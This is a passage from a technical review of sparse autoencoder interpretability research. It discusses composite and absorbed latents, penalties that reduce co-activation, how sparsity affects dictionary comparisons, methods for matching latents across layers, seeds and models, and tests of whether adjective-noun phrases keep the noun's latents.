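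Some of the composition that a meta-autoencoder finds, such as the first-letter components, may be absorption. If the Einstein latent has absorbed part of a general "starts with E" feature, the meta-autoencoder would detect that feature as a component. Absorption also removes co-firing without any change in the model.

A more direct test would check whether the narrow dictionary's latents for scientists, fame and Germany fire together on the tokens where the wide dictionary's Einstein latent fires. If they do, the wide dictionary has replaced a co-firing group with one latent. Similar decoder directions make this likely but don't prove it.

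Newer evidence also supports the optimistic reading. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model has basic features and derive that wider dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which typically turn a whole text into a single vector. Many latents in the small dictionaries were present in all the larger ones, and large enough dictionaries recovered both general features and their more specific children.

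These results are compatible with the GPT-2 experiments, because a wide dictionary can keep the general latents of a narrow one and add composites. They also complicate the idea that accurate dictionaries have little co-firing, since accurate latents for "dog" and "labrador" in a wide dictionary should both fire on every mention of a labrador.

How often training creates composites is also uncertain. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found no merged features in any autoencoder trained in toy experiments, even though merging is known to be optimal for a simple version of the problem. None of those autoencoders recovered all the true features either.

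GPT-2's wide dictionaries probably contain both new features and composites, so a decline in co-firing is not enough to show that a dictionary has reached the model's basic features.

### Training against composite latents

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) changed the training objective while keeping the width fixed. It added a penalty for similar decoder directions to BatchTopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 70, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% and the composition rate, measured with a meta-autoencoder, by 15%, while reconstruction became slightly worse. The composition rate fell partly by design, because the penalty discourages the shared directions that a meta-autoencoder detects. The fall in absorption is stronger evidence that some relations between latents come from training, because the model and the width stayed the same.

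Levinson built the meta-autoencoder into training. The main dictionary had 20,480 latents for layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with an L0 of 64, and the meta-autoencoder had 1,800 meta-latents. They trained in alternation, with ten steps for the dictionary and then five for the meta-autoencoder. If $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-autoencoder's reconstruction of the decoder direction $d_i$, the penalty on latent $i$ is

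$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i-\hat{d}_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The penalty is close to 1 when the meta-autoencoder rebuilds a latent's direction easily, and close to 0 when it can't. The dictionary's loss includes the average penalty times a weight $\lambda_2$, so training pushes each latent away from directions that a few shared components can reproduce.

Levinson compared nine settings with an ordinary dictionary trained on the same data, and counted co-activations on 35 million new tokens. The table gives the change in mean absolute phi, the average magnitude of the phi coefficient, with the change in reconstruction error in brackets.

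| Weight $\lambda_2$ | $\sigma^2=0.3$ | $\sigma^2=1$ | $\sigma^2=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9% (+2.0%) | −3.8% (+3.5%) | −3.5% (+1.8%) |
| 0.3 | −1.5% (+5.5%) | −7.5% (+9.3%) | −4.4% (+5.7%) |
| 1.0 | +3.8% (+13.1%) | +2.8% (+19.6%) | +2.6% (+13.5%) |

In the best setting, mean absolute phi fell by 7.5% and reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Replacing GPT-2's activations with dictionary reconstructions raised its next-token loss by 2.5% for the ordinary dictionary and 3.1% for the new one. At the strongest penalty weight, phi rose, which Levinson attributes to the penalty forcing directions apart even when they share structure for good reason.

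The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. The best joint dictionary had a mean absolute phi of about 0.00210, which is 7.5% lower than the 0.00227 of the ordinary dictionary used for comparison. However, four other ordinary dictionaries averaged 0.00215, varying by only about 0.00001, and the best joint dictionary is only about 2% below that average. The other eight joint settings were no better than ordinary training. Choosing the best of nine settings by the same measure also tends to exaggerate the improvement. The effect may be real, but it seems much smaller than 7.5%.

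The interpretability test is a more independent check. A language model reads a description of a latent and has to distinguish a real example of its activation from one whose most strongly activating tokens have been replaced with random tokens. Scores run from −1 to 1, and guessing scores 0. The average score rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, but the new latent scored higher than its closest match in only 51.6% of pairs.

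Levinson also gives examples of latents that the new training split by meaning. An ordinary latent for "too" covered both "too hot" and "me too", while the joint dictionary had a latent for each. A latent for "let" became three, for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. The separate latents weren't always easier to interpret, though. The original "too" latent scored 0.727, and its successors scored 0.681 and 0.174.

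The reported correlations also suggest that some of these divisions are incomplete. If latent $a$ has phi coefficients $r_1$ and $r_2$ with latents $b$ and $c$, then

$$\phi_{bc} \ge r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

The original "too" latent has phi coefficients of 0.710 and 0.799 with its successors, so the successors must have a phi of at least 0.14 with each other. In Gemma 2 9B, a latent covering both edible and browser "cookies" has coefficients of 0.741 with its food successor and 0.875 with one of its web successors, so those two successors must have a phi of at least 0.32. They fire together often, although their labels suggest they almost never should. The coefficients for "let" are consistent with a clean division.

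Results for Gemma 2 9B were weaker overall. Levinson used dictionaries of 65,536 latents that had not finished training and counted co-activations on only 5 million tokens. The changes in phi were small and inconsistent, except that the strongest penalty again raised it. Only the setting that worked best for GPT-2 Large clearly improved interpretability scores, by 8.6% in a sample of about 1,000 latents.

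### Is lower phi the right goal?

Levinson argues that most co-activation in a large dictionary comes from many latents that overlap slightly, so lower average co-activation should mean cleaner latents. But latents can also co-activate because their features are associated in the text, and an accurate dictionary should preserve those associations. A lower average doesn't show whether training has removed false associations or real ones.

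Absorption makes the problem worse. In the toy model, complete absorption turned a fairly strong positive phi between parent and child into a weak negative one, so the distorted dictionary would score better on mean absolute phi. The metric correctly penalizes composites of independent features, whose true phi is zero, so whether it ranks dictionaries correctly depends on how the underlying features are related.

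Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, use a penalty that targets only pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar direction and adds

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert z_i\rVert_2+\lVert z_j\rVert_2\big)$$

where $z_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ across a batch of tokens, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative. The paper describes this as penalizing co-activation, but the formula mainly discourages similar latents from taking turns. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on 100 tokens. One latent that represents it on all of them has a norm of 10. Two latents with the same direction that each cover 50 tokens have norms that add up to 14.1. If both instead fire at half strength on all 100 tokens, the sum is again 10, so the penalty doesn't discourage this kind of co-firing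 at all.

In dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, the penalty reduced both splitting and absorption while preserving reconstruction. Matryoshka dictionaries had even less of both, but reconstructed activations less accurately. Applying the penalty without regard to direction reduced absorption but made reconstruction much worse. If the penalty works by making general latents fire again alongside specific ones, it should raise phi for those pairs, so a better dictionary could have more co-activation.

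Effective rank is an alternative to phi for summarising co-activation across a dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses the effective rank of the co-activation matrix, which is low when a few combinations of latents dominate and high when firing is spread over many. This measures how varied the combinations are, but a dictionary with varied combinations isn't necessarily accurate.

### Sparsity changes the comparison

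L0 affects co-activation even more directly than width does. In Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found smaller clusters in dictionaries with a lower L0. The two versions of their cluster for "of" come from dictionaries with an L0 of about 80 and an L0 of 22. If exactly 80 latents fired on every token in the first dictionary and 22 in the second, they would have 3,160 and 231 co-firing pairs per token, respectively.

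A sparser dictionary can therefore look more independent simply because fewer latents are allowed to fire. In toy models, too low an L0 mixes correlated features into the same latents, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of this in real models. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents at many L0 values for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. For each dictionary of $h$ latents, they measured the average similarity of the decoder directions:

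$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i,d_j)\rvert$$

If many latents contain parts of the same correlated features, their directions overlap and $c_{dec}$ rises. In both models, $c_{dec}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The dictionaries also did best near that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, which tests how well a few latents can identify a labelled concept. This agreement makes the result more convincing because the two measures don't depend on each other. For Gemma, however, $c_{dec}$ was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values.

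There may not be one correct L0 for a whole dictionary. In layer 12 of Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. This may be because the L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU dictionaries, which set a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK dictionaries at high L0.

The estimate of 200 doesn't apply directly to GPT-2, but it raises a problem for the width comparisons. A wider dictionary has latents for more features, so more of them should be active on a typical token. In the GPT-2 series, L0 stayed near 43 while the width increased sixteenfold, so any shortage of active latents would grow with width, as would the incentive to combine features. If clusters reappeared when researchers raised L0 along with width, part of the decline that Clarke and colleagues found would be due to the limit on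 active latents.

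## Matching latents across layers, training runs and models by activation correlation

The stitching experiments compared latents by their decoder directions, which works because both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model. To compare dictionaries from different layers or models, researchers usually compare activations instead. They run the same text through both dictionaries, record every latent's activation on every token, and correlate each latent in one dictionary with each latent in the other. The calculation is the same as for co-activation within a dictionary, but here researchers take a very high correlation as evidence that two latents represent the same thing.

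### Turning correlations into pairs

Researchers then need a rule for choosing pairs. Suppose dictionary A has three latents, dictionary B has three, and their activations correlate as follows:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Many-to-one matching matches each latent in A to the most correlated latent in B, even if another latent in A has the same match. A1 and A2 both match to B1, A3 matches to B3, and the average correlation is 0.78. The result depends on the direction, since matching from B to A matches both B1 and B2 to A1 and leaves A2 unmatched.

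Greedy matching takes the highest correlation in the table, removes both latents, and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, which leaves A2 with B2, at a correlation of 0.20. The average correlation drops to 0.57.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. It pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for an average correlation of 0.75. A1's correlation is 0.10 lower than under greedy matching, but A2's is 0.65 higher. With a cut-off of 0.7, greedy matching would leave A2 unmatched, even though B1 fires in much the same places.

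None of these rules copes well with feature splitting. Suppose one dictionary has a single weekday latent and the other has seven latents that divide its firings equally. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure similarity with a correlation that doesn't subtract the averages:

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}}$$

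Here $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the two latents' activations. If one latent covers a share $s$ of another's energy, or mean squared activation, their similarity is $\sqrt{s}$. A latent for a single day that covers one seventh of a weekday latent's energy therefore has a similarity of 0.38 with it. A cut-off of 0.7 would reject all seven day latents as matches, although together they reproduce the weekday latent exactly.

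Optimal transport lets a latent divide its weight, defined as its share of the dictionary's total energy, among several partners. The method moves all the weight from one dictionary to the other, keeping the average dissimilarity between source and destination latents, weighted by the amount moved, as low as possible. In one comparison on a very small model, 99% of the weight of a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a similar latent in the other dictionary but made up only 55% of that latent's weight, a difference that a yes-or-no match would hide.

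### When firing and direction disagree

Decoder similarity is quicker to compute than activation correlation because it requires no text, but it can only compare vectors of the same length. It can't be computed between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 and 3,584 entries. Within one model, the vectors have the same length at every layer, but the direction for a concept may change from layer to layer. Activation correlation avoids both problems, though it requires running both dictionaries on the same tokens, so models that tokenize text differently need an extra alignment step.

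Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that the similarity of two latents' directions and the correlation of their activations don't constrain each other. Latents that point in the same direction may never fire together, for example when training splits one feature by context, and latents that point in perpendicular directions may always fire together in fixed proportion. Correlation matching would treat such a perpendicular pair as one latent in two dictionaries, even if they stand for different concepts that always appear together. Concepts occurring together in the text can therefore explain correlations between dictionaries as well as within them.

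### Links between layers

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, built a graph connecting latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small. Their dictionaries had 24,576 latents per layer, which gave about 300,000 latents and over 6 billion adjacent-layer pairs, and they ran them on 10 million tokens. They measured Pearson correlation, Jaccard similarity and conditional co-activation in both directions, as necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the later latent's firings on which the earlier latent also fires, and sufficiency is the share of the earlier latent's firings on which the later one also fires. For every measure except Pearson correlation, a latent counted as firing when its activation exceeded 20% of its maximum.

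A latent counted as "passed through" if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. A latent for "panic", for example, continued through the first six layers with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But more than half of the latents at each layer had no such counterpart in the next one, and the share rose to 80% in later layers.

These results don't show that GPT-2 discards most of its concepts from one layer to the next, because separately trained dictionaries match imperfectly even on the same layers. In a similar kind of dictionary for another small model, discussed below, the average best correlation between two training runs on the same layers was 0.81. That average means at least 15% of latents fell short of 0.95 without any change of layer, and probably many more did. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the missing latents remained in the part of the next layer's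 activations that its dictionary failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of this and suggest that the latents may have split or merged.

They also looked for links that resemble logic gates. For an AND-like link, they required a latent to have exactly two upstream neighbours with a necessity of at least 0.999. For example, a latent for Estonia almost never fired unless a latent for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones, both fired. For an OR-like link, they used sufficiency in the same way. When either of two latents for "currently" fired, one "currently" latent in the next layer nearly always fired too.

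These conditions are only half of what defines each gate. An AND gate also requires the downstream latent to fire whenever both upstream latents do, and an OR gate requires it not to fire when neither does. The "currently" example also has a simpler explanation. If one layer's dictionary split the concept into two latents and the next layer's didn't, the link would appear even if the model left the concept unchanged between the layers. Ablating an upstream latent tended to have more effect on downstream latents that correlated with it, but the relationship was weak.

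Later work has looked for ways to link latents that depend less on counting co-activations. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to link latents without text, using the product of one layer's decoder directions and another's encoder directions. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compares latents across layers as far apart as the first and the last, and its matches did well when a language model judged whether the paired latents had similar meanings. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer, so it needs no matching.

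*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, the public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same random seed. Latents in neighbouring layers may therefore match partly because their dictionaries began with the same weights.

A weak criterion can also make almost all latents look connected across layers. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied models trained on single-cell gene data and found almost no similarity between decoder directions in different layers. In one model, at least 97.4% of latents still counted as strongly linked to a later layer, but a latent qualified if its pointwise mutual information with any one later latent exceeded 3, which is easy to achieve with so many candidates.

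Cross-layer co-activation counts can be useful even when the cause of the links is unknown. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) recorded the ten strongest latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B for texts from one domain, after removing very common latents. They then scored new texts by how many of their latents, or pairs of latents in adjacent layers, had appeared in that domain. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of texts inside the domain from texts outside it, single latents scored 0.845 and adjacent-layer pairs scored 0.916. Chains of three layers gave no further improvement. The pairs carry information about the domain that single latents don't, but it could come from the text as easily as from the model's computation.

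### Two training runs on the same data

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* tested how much a dictionary depends on its random starting weights. The researchers trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched latents between dictionaries by applying the Hungarian algorithm to the weights rather than to activation correlations. They counted two latents as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings both paired them, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

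Only 42% of latents met this standard. Across nine runs, about 35% of the latents in one run's dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a latent with a clear label won't necessarily recur in another run.

Wider dictionaries generally agree less. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an extremely small dictionary of 15 latents, trained on whole sentences. Peng and colleagues repeated their training on an embedding model at three dictionary widths.

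| Model | Latents | Latents with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B, whole sentences | 15 | 93.3% |
| Embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The matching rules differ, and the widest embedding dictionary also had twice as many active latents per token as the narrower two. Allowing more active latents also reduces agreement. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable across seeds with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

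In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared activation functions using dictionaries of 16,384 latents for layer 7 of GPT-2. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a latent whose decoder similarity to it is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do.

| Dictionary | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
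|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The most reproducible dictionary is also the least accurate at reconstruction. Latents can be stable across runs without being correct, because every run minimises the same loss. In the toy models with too low an L0, mixed latents gave a lower loss, so we should expect them to recur whatever the seed. Recurrence does depend on something in the model, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, while automatic labels could still score well.

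### Different models

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. For each Pythia latent, the paper reports the highest Pearson correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 when Mamba was replaced by a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and 0.81 with a second set of dictionaries for the original Pythia. Most of the gap between Mamba's average and a perfect correlation of 1 therefore appears even when the language model stays the same.

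The same comparison for individual neurons found almost no similarity. This baseline shows the benefit of dictionaries, but it isn't a good test for chance matches between rare latents. Each score is the best of about 590,000 candidates, so a latent that fires only a few times could easily match one by luck.

Correlations close to 1 usually came from latents for single tokens, while latents for more complex patterns tended to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A strict cut-off would therefore remove many of the latents that matter most for studying how models combine concepts.

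In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether matched latents have similar relations to one another. They paired latents by activation correlation, then removed pairs that responded to punctuation or shared no top token. In most comparisons they kept only one latent per partner, which left 10–30% of the pairs. They compared the two sets of decoder directions with SVCCA, which finds linear combinations of coordinates that correlate across the paired latents. A score of 1 means perfect correlation.

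For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. This result applies only to the latents in each dictionary that passed the filters. The pairing used only 22,500 tokens, so a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would have fired about twice.

They then matched groups of latents on the same topic. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83, and 126 for the calendar scored 0.65. Shuffling the pairs within each group lowered the scores to 0.15 and 0.07. Random groups of the same size also scored lower than the real ones. The country group passed the shuffling test in the Pythia models but not between two generations of Gemma, where 21 latents scored 0.39 and the shuffled pairs averaged 0.17. This is some evidence that models arrange related concepts in similar ways, but the researchers chose the groups by keyword,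 not by co-activation.

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, repeated the Gemma 2 comparison with greedy matching. The best pair of layers scored 0.73, or 0.69 with many-to-one matching, while random pairings averaged between 0.005 and 0.034. When they merged topics, nature and people together scored 0.63, but countries and people scored only 0.03. The researchers suggest that models don't group countries with people, but the two scores come from different pairs of layers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the topics.

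*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) handles models with different tokenizers by cutting the text into windows that contain the same words for every model. It trains one dictionary for four models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The latents correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate dictionaries matched afterwards, though reconstruction was slightly worse. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because training explicitly pushes the models to use the same latents. With a shared dictionary, researchers could compare co-activation graphs from several models without matching the nodes first.

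### Does the group recur if its latents don't?

Individual latents should be hardest to reproduce in groups that nearly always fire together, because mixing the latents within such a group does not increase the number of active latents. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise notes that some freedom in the choice of directions can remain within a group of co-active latents. This happened with the dense latents, whose subspace recurred across seeds although the individual latents did not.

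Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with 32 dimensions, where eighty features had unrelated directions and twenty lay in a single plane. Across seeds, latents for the unrelated features almost always reappeared, while latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The dictionaries recovered the plane much better than the individual features in it.

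In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run spanned much the same subspace as those of another. This is weaker evidence than the toy model result because the subspace has an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap by about 60%. The comparison covers all unstable latents together, so it can't show whether a particular cluster of five or eight latents recurs.

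A cluster whose latents have no counterparts in another run therefore needs its own test. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the main $r$ dimensions of the cluster and of a candidate group in the other run. Their overlap is

$$R = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. $R$ is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $r/d$ for random ones in $d$ dimensions, or about 0.003 for two dimensions in GPT-2 Small. The researcher could pick the candidate group by its activation correlation with the cluster. Searching for a good candidate raises $R$, so the fair baseline is the same search run on random groups with similar firing rates. If the individual latents do have close counterparts, a high $R$ follows automatically and adds no evidence that they form a unit.

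Studies that match combinations of latents suggest that comparing groups of latents is worthwhile. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared graphs of how latents contribute to a model's output. Rewriting each latent's direction as a combination of a few directions from another run recovered 0.57 of a graph, compared with 0.22 for one-to-one matching. On the latents selected in one run, the combinations recovered 0.85, but only 0.47 when the other run's graph kept only its own selected latents. Co-activation graphs also drop everything below a cut-off, so they may lose shared structure in the same way. Comparing the groups before removing weak edges would be safer.

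## Changing the input one concept at a time

Comparing dictionaries can show whether a group of latents recurs, but not how the latents respond when one concept in the text changes. To study this, researchers compare the whole signatures of inputs that differ in a word or phrase. Under the simplest prediction, the union hypothesis, the signature of "yellow shovel" should be close to the union of the signatures of "yellow" and "shovel", because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. If this hypothesis fails, a co-activation graph can lack an edge between two concepts that the text combines.

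Suppose three inputs activate these latents:

| Input | Active latents |
|---|---|
| "shovel" | tool, digging, garden, metal, noun after "a" |
| "yellow" | colour, yellow, bright |
| "yellow shovel" | tool, digging, garden, colour, yellow, toy |

The union hypothesis predicts the eight latents in the first two rows. "Yellow shovel" activates five of them and one unexpected latent, "toy". The predicted and observed sets share five of nine latents, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.56. Recall, the share of predicted latents that fire, is 5/8, and precision, the share of firing latents that the hypothesis predicted, is 5/6. The lost-latent rate considers only the noun's latents:

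$$R = \frac{|S(\text{noun}) \setminus S(\text{adjective noun})|}{|S(\text{noun})|}$$

The numerator counts latents in the noun's signature $S$ that are missing from the phrase's. Two of the five are missing, so the rate is 40%. A lost latent isn't necessarily a mistake. Both losses here are reasonable, since a yellow shovel may well be a plastic toy and the noun no longer directly follows "a".

### The union hypothesis in a toy model

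Bolik and colleagues first checked that an autoencoder can satisfy the hypothesis. They placed 10, 50 or 100 nearly perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, let each fire independently on 20% of inputs, and trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty. They then presented features alone and in pairs. Jaccard overlap, recall and precision were mostly between 0.8 and 1. Narrow dictionaries scored lower, mainly because some latents that fired for a single feature stopped firing when a second was added. In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions, the scores rose sharply once the number of latents was comparable to the number of features.

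A score of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks, because untrained latents can also score high. If their encoder directions are random and they have no threshold, any one feature alone activates a given latent half the time. At least one of two features would activate it alone three quarters of the time. The two features together activate it half the time, and only when at least one of them would do so alone. Recall and Jaccard overlap are therefore about 0.67, and precision is 1.

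The largest test also had 5,000 features, so an average input contained 1,000 of them in 1,000 dimensions. That is hardly sparse, and probably no autoencoder could recover the individual features. The toy model shows that signatures can add up, but finding that they do is weak evidence that the latents are correct.

### Adding adjectives to a noun

For real models, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 chains that start with a noun and add compatible adjectives one at a time, up to five, mostly describing colour, size or condition. They inserted each phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded the signature on the noun's tokens. They used five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

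In the smallest Gemma model, the noun typically lost 20–60% of its latents. The pattern was similar in the other models. With one adjective, the loss was smaller in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in deep ones. Going from one adjective to five typically raised the loss by about 20 percentage points.

When the researchers compared each phrase in the chain with the one before it, adding the first adjective to the bare noun usually caused the largest loss. They suggest that the model treats a described object differently from an isolated noun. A simpler contributing factor is that only the first adjective separates the noun from "a".

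The researchers then checked whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the same forward pass. They applied the dictionary for the layer where a latent disappeared to the model's states in all earlier layers. If the latent had been active, they also classified its pre-activation at the layer where it disappeared as near zero or clearly negative.

| Model | Lost latents that were active in an earlier layer | Their pre-activation on the noun |
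|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Peaks at roughly 50–80% in middle layers | Mostly near zero |
| GPT-2 Small | Peaks at roughly 50–80% in middle layers | Mostly neither |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 40% throughout | Mostly near zero |
| Mistral 7B | About 80% in the few layers tested | Almost all negative |

In Gemma, most of these latents had been active on the noun itself. We would expect this if the noun starts with much the same state in both sentences and the adjective affects it later. However, when the loss occurs at a deeper layer, the search covers more layers, so a latent has more chances to fire at least once.

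The last column is harder to interpret. For the Gemma dictionaries, "near zero" covers anything within the latent's own threshold of zero, so it includes latents that only just failed to fire. For dictionaries without learned thresholds, the researchers used a cut-off of 0.1 regardless of how large pre-activations usually are, so Mistral's apparent suppression could partly reflect the scale of its pre-activations. In GPT-2, a latent that is neither near zero nor negative must be above 0.1 on at least one token of the noun. This dictionary uses TopK, so stronger latents probably took its place.

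### Signatures and human categories

Bolik and colleagues also tested whether concepts that people consider similar have similar signatures. They built on *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), which compared how more than 40 language models group concepts with results from classic psychology experiments on categories. The models broadly agreed with people about which items belong together, but missed finer distinctions such as typicality (people judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin).

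The new test replaced the cosine similarity of the model's states with the Jaccard overlap of their signatures. The researchers sorted the words into as many clusters as there were human categories, then used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the clusters matched the categories. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The table gives each model's best layer.

| Model | Model states | Signatures, by dictionary |
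|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27–0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Signatures generally did no better than the original states, and in GPT-2 and Llama they did clearly worse. For Gemma 3 27B, the choice among six dictionaries mattered more than the choice between signatures and states, which is a reason to try several dictionaries when using signature overlap to measure similarity.

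For typicality, the correlation with human rankings was close to zero in most categories, both for signatures and for the model's own states. Signature overlap followed the similarity of states at the same layer. At least by this measure, the states didn't show the distinction either, so its absence from the signatures can't be attributed much to the dictionary. The test also compares separate words, so it provides little evidence about how concepts combine.

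### Why a noun loses its latents

Bolik and colleagues conclude from these experiments that latents don't compose as a simple bag of features. The adjective chains rule out the strictest version of that idea, in which a noun has a fixed set of latents and adjectives only add to it. But the lost-latent rate tests only half of the union hypothesis, because it ignores the adjective's latents. It also doesn't show whether the model, the autoencoder or both cause the loss.

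One possibility is that the model really changes its representation of the noun, since attention can bring in the adjective and other earlier text. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) provides a baseline for how much any context matters. Mei and Ma changed the text around a target phrase and compared the signatures on the phrase's last token, averaging over 1,000 prompts and 27 dictionaries from eight models.

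| Change to the prompt | Original latents that fell silent | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence added before it | 47% | 0.38 |
| Distracting instruction added before it | 49% | 0.36 |
| Formatting wrapper, such as "Prompt:" | 48% | 0.38 |
| Extra punctuation | 19% | 0.69 |
| One word replaced elsewhere | 13% | 0.78 |

In one example prompt, an irrelevant sentence about a closed office window is added to a text about tickets for a jazz concert. On average, adding irrelevant sentences silenced nearly half of the target phrase's latents, about as much as adding one adjective does in a deep layer. The comparison is rough because the texts and dictionaries differ, but it suggests that much of the loss is unrelated to combining concepts. A fairer test of composition would compare each adjective with an unrelated word or sentence added to the same prompt.

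Mei and Ma also blocked attention to the added text in Pythia-70M. The recurring changes in latent activation shrank to 5.5% of their original size for irrelevant sentences and 9.6% for distracting instructions. This is good evidence that the model's own computation causes most of the change in Pythia-70M, though added sentences had an unusually strong effect on this model.

Thresholds can turn a modest change in the model's state into a large change in the signature. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an active latent stays active in a paraphrase of the text. In TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, 94.1% of the active latents closest to the cut-off became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

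The paper's "rare" latents, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active after paraphrasing 65% of the time with 32 active latents per token, but only 50% of the time with 128. Dictionary width made little difference. Raising the number of active latents improved reconstruction but also included more latents that were barely strong enough to count as active. The "rare" latents are not especially unusual, because the average latent in a dictionary of 12,288 with 128 active fires on about 1% of tokens.

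Simple addition could have the same effect. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal et al., 2025) added the vectors for two words, such as "book" and "store", and compared the sum with the vector for the compound. The average cosine similarity across three modern embedding models was 0.77. If "yellow" and "shovel" have perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the phrase's vector is their sum scaled back to that length, the shovel component shrinks to 71% of its original size. A latent at 1.3 times its threshold on "shovel" would then fall to 0.92 times its threshold and stop firing, even though the vectors combined perfectly.

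The lost-latent rate gives such a latent the same weight as the strongest one in the signature. Weighting each latent by its activation on the bare noun would show how much of the noun's representation disappears.

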